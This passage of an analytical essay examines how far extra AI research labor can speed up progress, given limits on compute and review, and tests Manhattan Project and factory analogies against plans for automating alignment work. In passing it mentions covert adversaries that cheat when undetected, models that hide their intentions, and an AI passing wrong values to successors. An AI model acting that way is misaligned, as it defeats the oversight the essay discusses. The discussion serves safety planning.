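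That limit applies to the time one project takes. If the team spends those 20 days waiting for cells to grow, it can work on other projects in the meantime, and the laboratory's total output can rise more than fivefold. If every project needs 20 days on the same machine, the machine limits the laboratory's total output. If the machine was already busy all the time, speeding up the other work wouldn't increase output at all.

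In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models bottlenecks more generally. AI's effect depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress. Suppose AI can do 80 percent of the tasks, and its cost falls from the same as people's to almost nothing. If progress is only as fast as the slowest task, the same budget produces five times as much progress, which matches Amdahl's limit. If the bottleneck is milder, so that more of one task can partly make up for less of another, his formula can give 25 times as much.

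Both results assume that the laboratory moves its money to the tasks AI can't do and can hire more people for them at the same pay. If those people are scarce, the gains will be smaller.

### Charles Jones's production function

Amdahl's law doesn't account for researchers duplicating one another's work. Another economist, Charles Jones, included this in a 1995 model of how research produces ideas. In simplified notation,

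new ideas per year = *c* · *L*ᵃ · *A*ᵇ

where *L* is the number of researchers, *A* is the stock of existing ideas, and *c* is a constant. If *a* were 1, twice as many researchers would produce twice as many ideas. Jones argued that *a* is probably below 1, because some of them will make the same discovery. If *a* is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers produce only ten times as many ideas.

Copying could raise or lower this exponent. Instances with the same weights and instructions tend to try the same things, as Anthropic's teams did in August. If a thousand copies had the same idea, they would accomplish only as much as one researcher, and *a* would be zero. People also duplicate work, because they don't know what others have tried or because they are racing rivals for credit. But instances can search a shared record before starting, and a manager can give each a different problem.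 On a long list of separate tasks, *a* could be close to 1.

Going from one instance to a thousand multiplies the output of ideas by about 8 if the exponent *a* is 0.3, 32 if it is 0.5, and 251 if it is 0.8. A laboratory that plans to add many copies could measure its own exponent by comparing how many distinct, useful results ten instances and a hundred instances produce with the same experimental computing per instance.

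The exponent *b* describes how existing knowledge affects further discovery. Earlier ideas can make new ones easier to find, but researchers also tend to use up the easy ideas first. If the second effect is strong, a laboratory needs more and more labor to keep making discoveries at the same rate.

### Sharing processors between researchers and experiments

AI research has an unusual bottleneck because the researchers and their experiments can run on the same hardware. Every processor that runs an instance is one that could have run an experiment. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to describe how the two work together:

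software progress ∝ labor⁰·⁵⁵ × compute⁰·⁴⁵

If research labor grows tenfold while compute (the computing power available for experiments) stays the same, progress increases by a factor of 10⁰·⁵⁵, or about 3.5. If compute also grows tenfold, so does progress.

If instances do all the labor and the total number of processors is fixed, this formula implies that progress is fastest when 55 percent of the processors run instances and 45 percent run experiments. A laboratory that used 90 percent for instances would progress about a third more slowly, despite having far more researchers.

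### Whether compute or labor is the tighter limit

Inference Magazine's early 2025 essay *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI companies have enough researchers but too little compute for experiments. It quotes a Google DeepMind researcher's guess that the Gemini program would go about five times faster with ten times the compute. In a formula like Greenblatt's, that guess would mean an exponent of about 0.7 on compute.

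The essay concludes that a company should run no copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are only as good as those of its best people. This is probably too strong, because Anthropic's agents cost about $4 an hour in model use in August, and running one would take very little from the budget of a large experiment. The argument becomes more persuasive when a company is already running thousands of copies and is deciding whether to add another.

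Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* makes a related argument about whether AI systems could keep improving their own software on a fixed stock of processors. The crux is how easily extra thinking can replace missing experiments. Economists measure this kind of replacement by the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. When *σ* is 1, as in Greenblatt's formula, more labor always helps, though by less each time. When *σ* is below 1, there is a ceiling:

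progress = (½*L*ʳ + ½*C*ʳ)^(1/*r*), with *r* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

This version counts both inputs as equally important at the start, when *L* and *C* are both 1. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in American manufacturing. With that value and a fixed amount of compute, unlimited labor would make progress only about five times faster. The table compares this with the other two formulas:

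| Model, with compute or experiment time fixed | 10 times the labor | 100 times | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amdahl's law, with 20 percent of the project fixed | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| Elasticity of 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| Greenblatt's formula | 3.5 | 12.6 | No limit |

The models' predictions differ fairly little for ten times the labor but a great deal for a hundred times. A laboratory could therefore get good results from its first large increase in labor and still be close to a ceiling. Epoch AI says it knows of no good estimate of *σ* for AI research, and factories may be a poor guide to it.

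The case for labor is that researchers can reduce the compute they need by writing faster code, testing ideas on smaller models, or stopping failing runs early. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which people had eight hours to speed up a script for training a model. People using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Claude Opus 4.6. If such a script runs twice as fast, the same processors can run twice as many experiments. In Sherburn's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less computing time than the best human expert.

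These savings are evidence against a fixed ceiling on the speedup like the one in Amdahl's law, since the slow part can itself get shorter. But the savings may run out, and some experiments can't get much smaller because researchers need to see how a large model behaves.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

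The estimate relies mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR thinks AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

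Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much extra labor such an acceleration would take. Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment. The calculation has four steps:

1. Models improve through better software and through more compute for training. If only the software improves faster, it has to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
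2. Software progress needs both labor and experiments. If they matter equally and compute for experiments doesn't grow faster than before, labor has to increase by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the laboratory needs still more labor to maintain its pace.
4. The total is therefore perhaps ten times as much labor.

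Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which fits. If both figures are right, ten times the labor has produced only about twice the overall progress. That would be a large bottleneck, but Cotra assumed much of it at the second step, and the staff's impressions are a weak check.

Cotra adds that a tenfold increase is more like giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside than giving each a team of ten. In Charles Jones's terms, a researcher who works ten times faster doesn't duplicate anyone's work and can use each result to plan the next step. A laboratory may therefore gain more from running its AI instances faster than from running more of them.

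Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration is due to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company whose researchers become more productive also has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. If labor and experimental compute both rise tenfold, labor contributes a factor of 3.5 in Greenblatt's formula and compute a factor of 2.8, a split of 55 to 45 on a logarithmic scale. Applying that split to METR's 80 percent would reduce AI's own share to 44 percent.

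Tadepalli infers the extra compute mainly from Anthropic's incentives. Separating its contribution from AI's is also partly an accounting choice, because Anthropic may have bought the compute only once AI made it useful. The distinction still matters to someone planning a surge, because copying Anthropic's use of AI without also expanding experiments might produce a much smaller acceleration.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. That is evidence against a ceiling very close to the present level. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't see whether METR expected compute to be plentiful or expected Anthropic to buy more. The benchmarks also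 mostly have clear answers, so they leave out research that people have to judge.

### A growing backlog of ideas

In other sciences too, AI may produce ideas faster than laboratories can test them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, identifies how to check AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that research agents raise for science funders and policymakers.

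Research can speed up even while its backlog of untested ideas grows. Suppose a laboratory used to come up with ten ideas a week and test all ten. With AI, it comes up with 15 and tests 12. Its backlog grows by three ideas a week, but it tests 20 percent more ideas. It may also test better ones, since it has more to choose from. A backlog can also shrink if AI speeds up testing more than coming up with ideas.

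In many sciences, experiments involve cells, patients or instruments that AI can't easily speed up. AI research has fewer such delays because its experiments run on computers, but a backlog can still form if a thousand AI instances propose experiments for the same processors.

### Whether alignment research needs less compute

If alignment research needs less compute than work on making models more capable, abundant labor should help it more. Suppose capabilities research follows Greenblatt's formula, but the exponents for alignment research are 0.8 on labor and 0.2 on compute. With ten times the labor and no extra compute, alignment research would go 6.3 times faster and capabilities research only 3.5 times faster. Alignment research could then gain ground in the race Carlsmith describes. The exponents for alignment are invented, and the real ones could favor either kind of research.

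Some alignment research needs little compute. Anthropic's August teams tested each method by training a small model for about half an hour on one processor. Working out which dangers a safety plan should cover may need no experiments. Capabilities researchers use small models too, but they eventually have to test whether an idea still works in a very expensive training run.

Alignment researchers often have to do the same. For example, when Wen and colleagues tried a method from the agents on a production model, it showed no clear improvement. Researchers who want to know whether a large model hides its intentions have to study that model, and they may need to run it thousands of times to catch rare behavior. Using AI systems to monitor other AI systems also takes compute for as long as the monitored systems are running.

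Most plausibly, alignment research needs less compute to find promising ideas but about as much to confirm the ones that matter most. A surge could then quickly produce many candidate methods that can't be tested until time on the largest models is available. Conceptual work would avoid that delay, but it depends heavily on reviewers' time.

A company can give an alignment project too little compute even if the project needs little. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but that Anthropic dropped the check partway through. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes making compute allocation one of three things that the public can track. A figure for safety research would be more useful if the company also reported how long alignment experiments wait for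 processors compared with other work.

### Expanding the slow inputs first

Like past surges, a surge in AI research labor will also run into the next scarce input, because research needs several inputs that can't fully replace one another, whether or not the researchers are human. NIH's troubles with trainees and careers don't carry over to AI instances. The advice to expand a workforce gradually doesn't apply to the instances either, but it still applies to data centers and to the human staff who supervise the work.

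Timing is a bigger problem with AI research labor than in past surges. NIH took five years to double its budget, but a laboratory with enough processors can start a thousand AI instances in a day. Building more data centers or training people to judge alignment research may take years, so the laboratory should start both well before it needs them. It should also write its briefings early.

Planners can't identify the next bottleneck from history alone, since wartime science and biomedical research had different ones. They can look for it by tracking the number of untested hypotheses, experiments queued for processors, and finished results awaiting review. If experiments are piling up, a laboratory could stop some of its AI instances for a week and use their processors to run them. If it gets more usable results that week, it had been running too many AI researchers.

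## What do current plans borrow from past surges, and does it hold?

Comparisons between AI and wartime research are common in American politics. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI. In February 2025, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2," as Gibbons reports in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026). The commission and Wright wanted more capable AI, but people who want more alignment research have borrowed from the same history, as well as from factories and trading firms. Their advice about organizing people holds up much better than their advice about organizing AI instances.

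### Recruiting senior scientists

*Industrializing a small field* begins with the slow start of the American bomb effort. British physicists calculated that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium, not tons, and sent a report to the head of the American uranium committee, Lyman Briggs, who put it in his safe and told nobody. The physicist Mark Oliphant eventually flew over from Britain and pressed American scientists until they acted. The essay credits the wider mobilization mostly to Vannevar Bush, who personally recruited a few academic leaders, including the presidents of MIT and Harvard.

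The essay argues that AI safety funders neglect this kind of recruiting. For example, researchers who study how to check up on AI developers have adopted the idea of a "covert adversary" from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. A covert adversary cheats only if it has a good chance of getting away with it. The essay reports that a search found no public sign that any AI safety funder had offered either cryptographer money to do more.

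Bush's method worked because good scientists already have jobs, and because a respected one brings students and colleagues along. AI instances have no jobs to leave or colleagues to bring, so the method doesn't help start or direct them. But it may be even more useful for recruiting people, because a surge of AI labor needs people who can judge its results. A cryptographer with twenty years' experience can start judging new protocols almost at once.

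Bush also recruited at a time when scientists broadly agreed on the danger. Van Merwijk (2022), in *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, doubted that many top AI scientists would join such an effort, even for very large sums, because they lacked a shared understanding of the problem. Funders may therefore have to persuade senior people as well as pay them. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* issued an open call for founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives, but this still depends on people coming forward.

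The story of Briggs's safe does show why a laboratory using AI instances needs a person, or at least a program that keeps running, to check whether important results have gone unanswered. Oliphant knew the report mattered and kept wondering why nobody had answered it. But an instance that finds something important may stop running an hour later, and its report will be one of thousands.

### From craft work to assembly lines

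*Building AI Research Fleets*, an essay from early 2025, takes its precedents from automation. Factory owners broke the craftsman's job into simple, repeatable tasks along an assembly line instead of building mechanical craftsmen. Trading firms likewise ended up with a mixture of programs, engineers and other specialists, not just a faster trader. The essay therefore advises laboratories to reorganize around many specialized agents instead of waiting for an AI system that can replace a researcher. Some agents would review the literature, for instance, while others ran experiments or proved theorems.

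Specialization raised factory output partly because workers got faster with practice, lost less time switching between tasks, and could learn one small job quickly. These reasons mostly don't apply to AI instances, which start with all of the model's skills and don't improve through practice alone.

There are other reasons to give instances narrow jobs. A small task leaves more room in the context for relevant material. An instance that only reads papers doesn't need permission to start training runs. A checker that hasn't seen the author's reasoning may be less likely to repeat it. A laboratory could therefore end up with something like an assembly line, but it should divide the work by what each instance needs to see and do.

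The essay also defends waste, such as having thousands of instances test slight variations of one approach when almost all of them will fail. It compares this to early shipping containers that traveled half empty. Such waste is reasonable when a program can score the attempts, but not when people have to read each one.

The essay's other recommendations are mostly about people. Laboratories should keep their documentation up to date, put someone in charge of automation, and tolerate early mistakes while they improve quality control. Factories and trading firms had to make similar changes because employees tend to keep their old habits when their tools change. People in AI laboratories do too, so this part of the precedent holds.

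Some readers objected to the idea of a fleet. One said that a lot of automation in finance is ordinary tools and plug-ins, and expected AI safety to use a similarly complicated mixture. Another worried that thinking of AI as a "drop-in remote worker" would lead companies to build more independent agents than they should. Both objections apply to any plan that treats AI instances as employees. If one ordinary program can run all of a laboratory's standard tests, the laboratory doesn't need fifty agents to do it, or anyone to supervise them.

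### The atomic bomb as a reference case

In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) treats the bomb's development as only a partial guide to new technologies such as AI. Five countries tried to build a bomb during the Second World War, so he can compare the successful American program with four that didn't produce one in time. He also lists ways the new technologies differ: the world isn't on the brink of total war, the technologies aren't weapons, and companies may lead the work instead of governments. He thinks there are probably many more differences, but none of those he lists concerns who does the research.

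Ord draws the steps toward a bomb as a diagram. Some steps were all necessary, while others were alternatives, such as the different ways to separate uranium. The United States paid for many of the alternatives at once. Suppose a project has three necessary steps, and any one method has a 60 percent chance of completing a step. With one method per step, the chance of completing all three is

0.6³ ≈ 22 percent

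With two methods per step that fail independently, each step has a 1 − 0.4² = 84 percent chance of success, and the chance of completing all three is

0.84³ ≈ 59 percent

If the two methods always fail together, the chance falls back to 22 percent.

The bomb programs had both independent and shared failures. For two years, the Americans didn't realize that a uranium bomb relying on slow neutrons would fizzle as heat drove the uranium apart before the reaction could finish. British physicists had found the problem and the solution, and told them. But the American and Soviet centrifuge teams both committed too early to a basic design and considered only minor changes to it. After the war, small teams in both countries got centrifuges to work with existing engineering techniques, and the centrifuges were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods.

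The advice to try several methods holds for AI instances if the laboratory keeps the methods separate. But a second team of copies would be a poor substitute for the British physicists, who could catch the American mistake because they had thought about the problem independently.

Ord also shows how much depended on political support. The United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the three years before it made a major commitment and $1.8 billion in the three years after. Most of the money went into industrial plants, so the lesson holds regardless of who does the research. An alignment effort that needs a lot of computing power would also need support from people who control large budgets.

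*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) explains that Ord also rejects proposals to leave most AI safety work until shortly before very powerful AI arrives. His reason is that Soviet spies got into even Los Alamos. If ideas leak at a similar rate, rivals will be close behind the leading AI project, so it will have little time for safety work.

Because AI labor can be copied, a thief who steals a model's weights gets a trained workforce as well as ideas, so a leak could shorten the leader's advantage even more than it did in the 1940s. But copying could also let AI labor get more done in the time available. If it made alignment research four times as fast, a three-month lead would allow a year's work at the old pace. Reviewing the results would have to become four times as fast too, and review is harder to speed up than production. Ord's advice to start early therefore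 still seems right, especially for work that depends on people.

### A Manhattan Project for alignment

Several writers have called for a Manhattan Project to make AI safe, but they have different parts of the original in mind:

- Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) proposes a "San Francisco Project" that would bring together the brightest minds of a generation.
- The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) wants the government to make the leading AI companies cooperate on safety research, and to build secure data centers cut off from outside networks.
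- The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *How Trump can make AI safe*, a commentary by the entrepreneur Judd Rosenblatt, asks for far more money for neglected approaches to alignment, with many of them under way at once.

Bringing the best people together helps when they are scarce and know things they haven't written down. It still makes sense for human experts, who can question one another and settle disagreements in person. A developer doesn't get the same benefit from gathering copies of a model in one place, because the copies already have the same knowledge and can exchange messages from anywhere.

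Secure facilities carry over well from wartime research to AI. Wartime laboratories had to protect documents and stop people from talking. An AI project has to protect the model weights and stop agents from reaching outside systems, and an isolated data center helps with both. Agents inside it could still work from a saved copy of the research literature.

Funding neglected approaches also makes sense for both people and AI instances, but for different reasons. A scientist may avoid an unpopular approach because it could harm their career. AI instances have no careers, but Anthropic's agents still mostly followed the published literature, so someone would have to assign them the neglected approaches.

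The Foundation for American Innovation's proposal also includes what it calls a jobs program for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. In 2023, this work was labor-intensive, and few people had the computing resources to do it. If AI agents can now do much of the routine work, there is less reason to hire so many people, but still as much reason to give outside researchers access to models and processors.

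The same proposal would have the government train models far more powerful than companies could then profitably build, to learn early how they behave. It compares an upper estimate of $200 million for training GPT-4 with the Manhattan Project's $24 billion in today's money, 120 times as much. By training such models, the safety project would also advance AI capabilities. Nolan's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) reports that Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks warned that treating the AI race like the Manhattan Project could backfire. Their warning applies to this proposal, but much less to one that only pays for alignment research on existing models.

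Van Merwijk's main doubt was whether alignment researchers had a good enough roadmap. He also doubted that even 40 highly motivated top AI scientists could solve alignment in a few years, because conceptual progress is hard to divide among many people. A commenter added that the atomic bomb's designers could estimate how long they needed from the amount of uranium a bomb required and the rate at which they could separate it. Nobody can do a similar calculation for alignment.

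More AI instances wouldn't remove this difficulty. If each conceptual step depends on the one before, a thousand instances can't work on all the steps at once, though faster instances could shorten each step. Van Merwijk suggests first doing research to narrow the possible approaches, so that a large effort has something to develop.

### Plans that don't argue from history

Chen and colleagues propose that agents search for methods while people choose the benchmarks and refine the results, but they don't cite any wartime precedent for this division of labor. Wen and colleagues justify using agents on the grounds that human researchers are the bottleneck, with more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. Governments held much the same belief about scientists when they began past surges.

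The plan also resembles OSRD's contracts, which stated an objective and left the method to the researchers. This depends on someone noticing when the objective is wrong. OSRD's contractors knew what their work was for, and some went to the front and saw how soldiers used it. An agent told to raise a score has less reason to question whether the score measures the right thing. A laboratory could ask its agents to report doubts about a benchmark, and reward good objections as well as higher scores.

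Choosing benchmarks takes some human labor. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand for each benchmark they considered. Covering the ten faults took roughly 40 to 60 benchmarks, or 2,000 to 3,000 items, not counting rejected benchmarks. At two minutes per item, that would take one person about 70 to 100 hours. The work grows with the number of faults, not the number of agents, so this part of the plan suits a very large AI workforce.

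But the benchmarks need replacing as models improve, and some faults have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor to measure in weaker models. Chen and colleagues also expect harder faults to appear only when agents work for days. If one test took 48 hours instead of 30 minutes, the same processor could run only about one ninety-sixth as many tests, and adding agents would mostly lengthen the queue for processors.

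The last step, in which people refine the agents' methods, assumes that people can spot the flaws in those methods. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes testing this assumption by giving safety researchers faulty AI work without telling them which parts are wrong. Researchers who missed simple flaws could hardly be expected to catch subtle ones. The author now thinks the original design mostly doesn't work, but that a similar experiment might. OSRD also relied on expert reviewers without measuring how many errors they missed, though field tests could expose some of those errors later.

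The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt offers another way to divide the work. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, distinguishes:

- Empirical research, which means designing and running experiments once people have decided what they are aiming for.
- Conceptual research, which means working out what to aim for, how to achieve it and how to measure it.
- Direct alignment work, which means making a particular AI system more aligned, for instance by checking its training data or supervising it during training.

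Carlsmith sorts research by how people can judge it, while Cotton-Barratt focuses more on what each type needs before AI can do it. Empirical alignment research needs nearly the same abilities as research on making AI more capable, so Cotton-Barratt expects companies to automate it anyway. He therefore sees little need to speed up that automation and gives more priority to the work that makes the experiments useful, such as deciding what to measure. For this reason, he classes benchmark design as conceptual research, although in practice the people who run experiments often design the benchmarks too.

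This division assumes that one group can set the goals and another can run the experiments without losing much information between them. Factories and wartime agencies made similar assumptions, though OSRD eventually sent scientists to the military's field tests. A researcher who runs an experiment may notice that the measure is misleading, and can change it the same afternoon. If agents run the experiments and people design the measures, the agents have to report the problem to the designers. Having the designers run a few experiments themselves would help.

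Past surges offer much less guidance on direct alignment work, because wartime scientists trained newcomers but couldn't rewrite their motives. Anthropic says it might one day want Claude to align its stronger successors directly. Cotton-Barratt goes further and imagines an AI system that reflects on each change to itself and accepts those that would make it more aligned. The system would need to be honest with itself and care about being aligned from the start, and he acknowledges that people would have trouble confirming this. An AI with the wrong values could pass them on to its successors, whereas a laboratory that recruited a scientist with the wrong loyalties could expect those loyalties to stay with that person.

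### The case for using the precedents anyway

Current plans borrow from past surges because there is little else to learn from. Anthropic's teams were small and worked for a week at most, and nobody has yet watched an AI research workforce through several years of changing budgets, rival departments and new leaders. Historical records cover all of these, and they include mistakes that no short experiment would reveal, such as a committee head locking away the most important report he had received.

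People will also still run the institutions. They will decide how much to spend on safety, which results to act on and when to stop, and they can delay or ignore good advice however it was produced. So the bomb may also be a useful precedent for the motives of people who build AI. *Why would anyone build it?* (Tallarita, 2026) uses its history to examine why scientists kept working on it when they thought it could wipe out humanity, and finds that their reasons resemble those AI developers give today. That comparison doesn't depend on whether the developers' assistants are human.

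Hatz makes a broader case for keeping the analogy after reviewing 43 works that draw lessons for AI governance from nuclear history. Some uses don't need the two technologies to be very similar. People can take concepts from the history to describe a problem, use it to avoid policies that are likely to fail, and consider ambitious proposals that they would otherwise dismiss. Finding out why a successful nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI is useful too. For example, a laboratory that works out why a second team of copies can't replace the British physicists learns what kind of second team it needs.

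Using history to make ambitious proposals respectable is the most doubtful of these, because it can help a bad proposal as easily as a good one. A politician who hears "Manhattan Project" may think of secrecy and a race against an enemy when the speaker meant only a large budget. Hatz points out that policymakers already use the analogy, so it won't disappear if researchers ignore it. Researchers can ask anyone who proposes a Manhattan Project for alignment whether they mean its recruiting, security, budget or parallel methods, and then examine that part.
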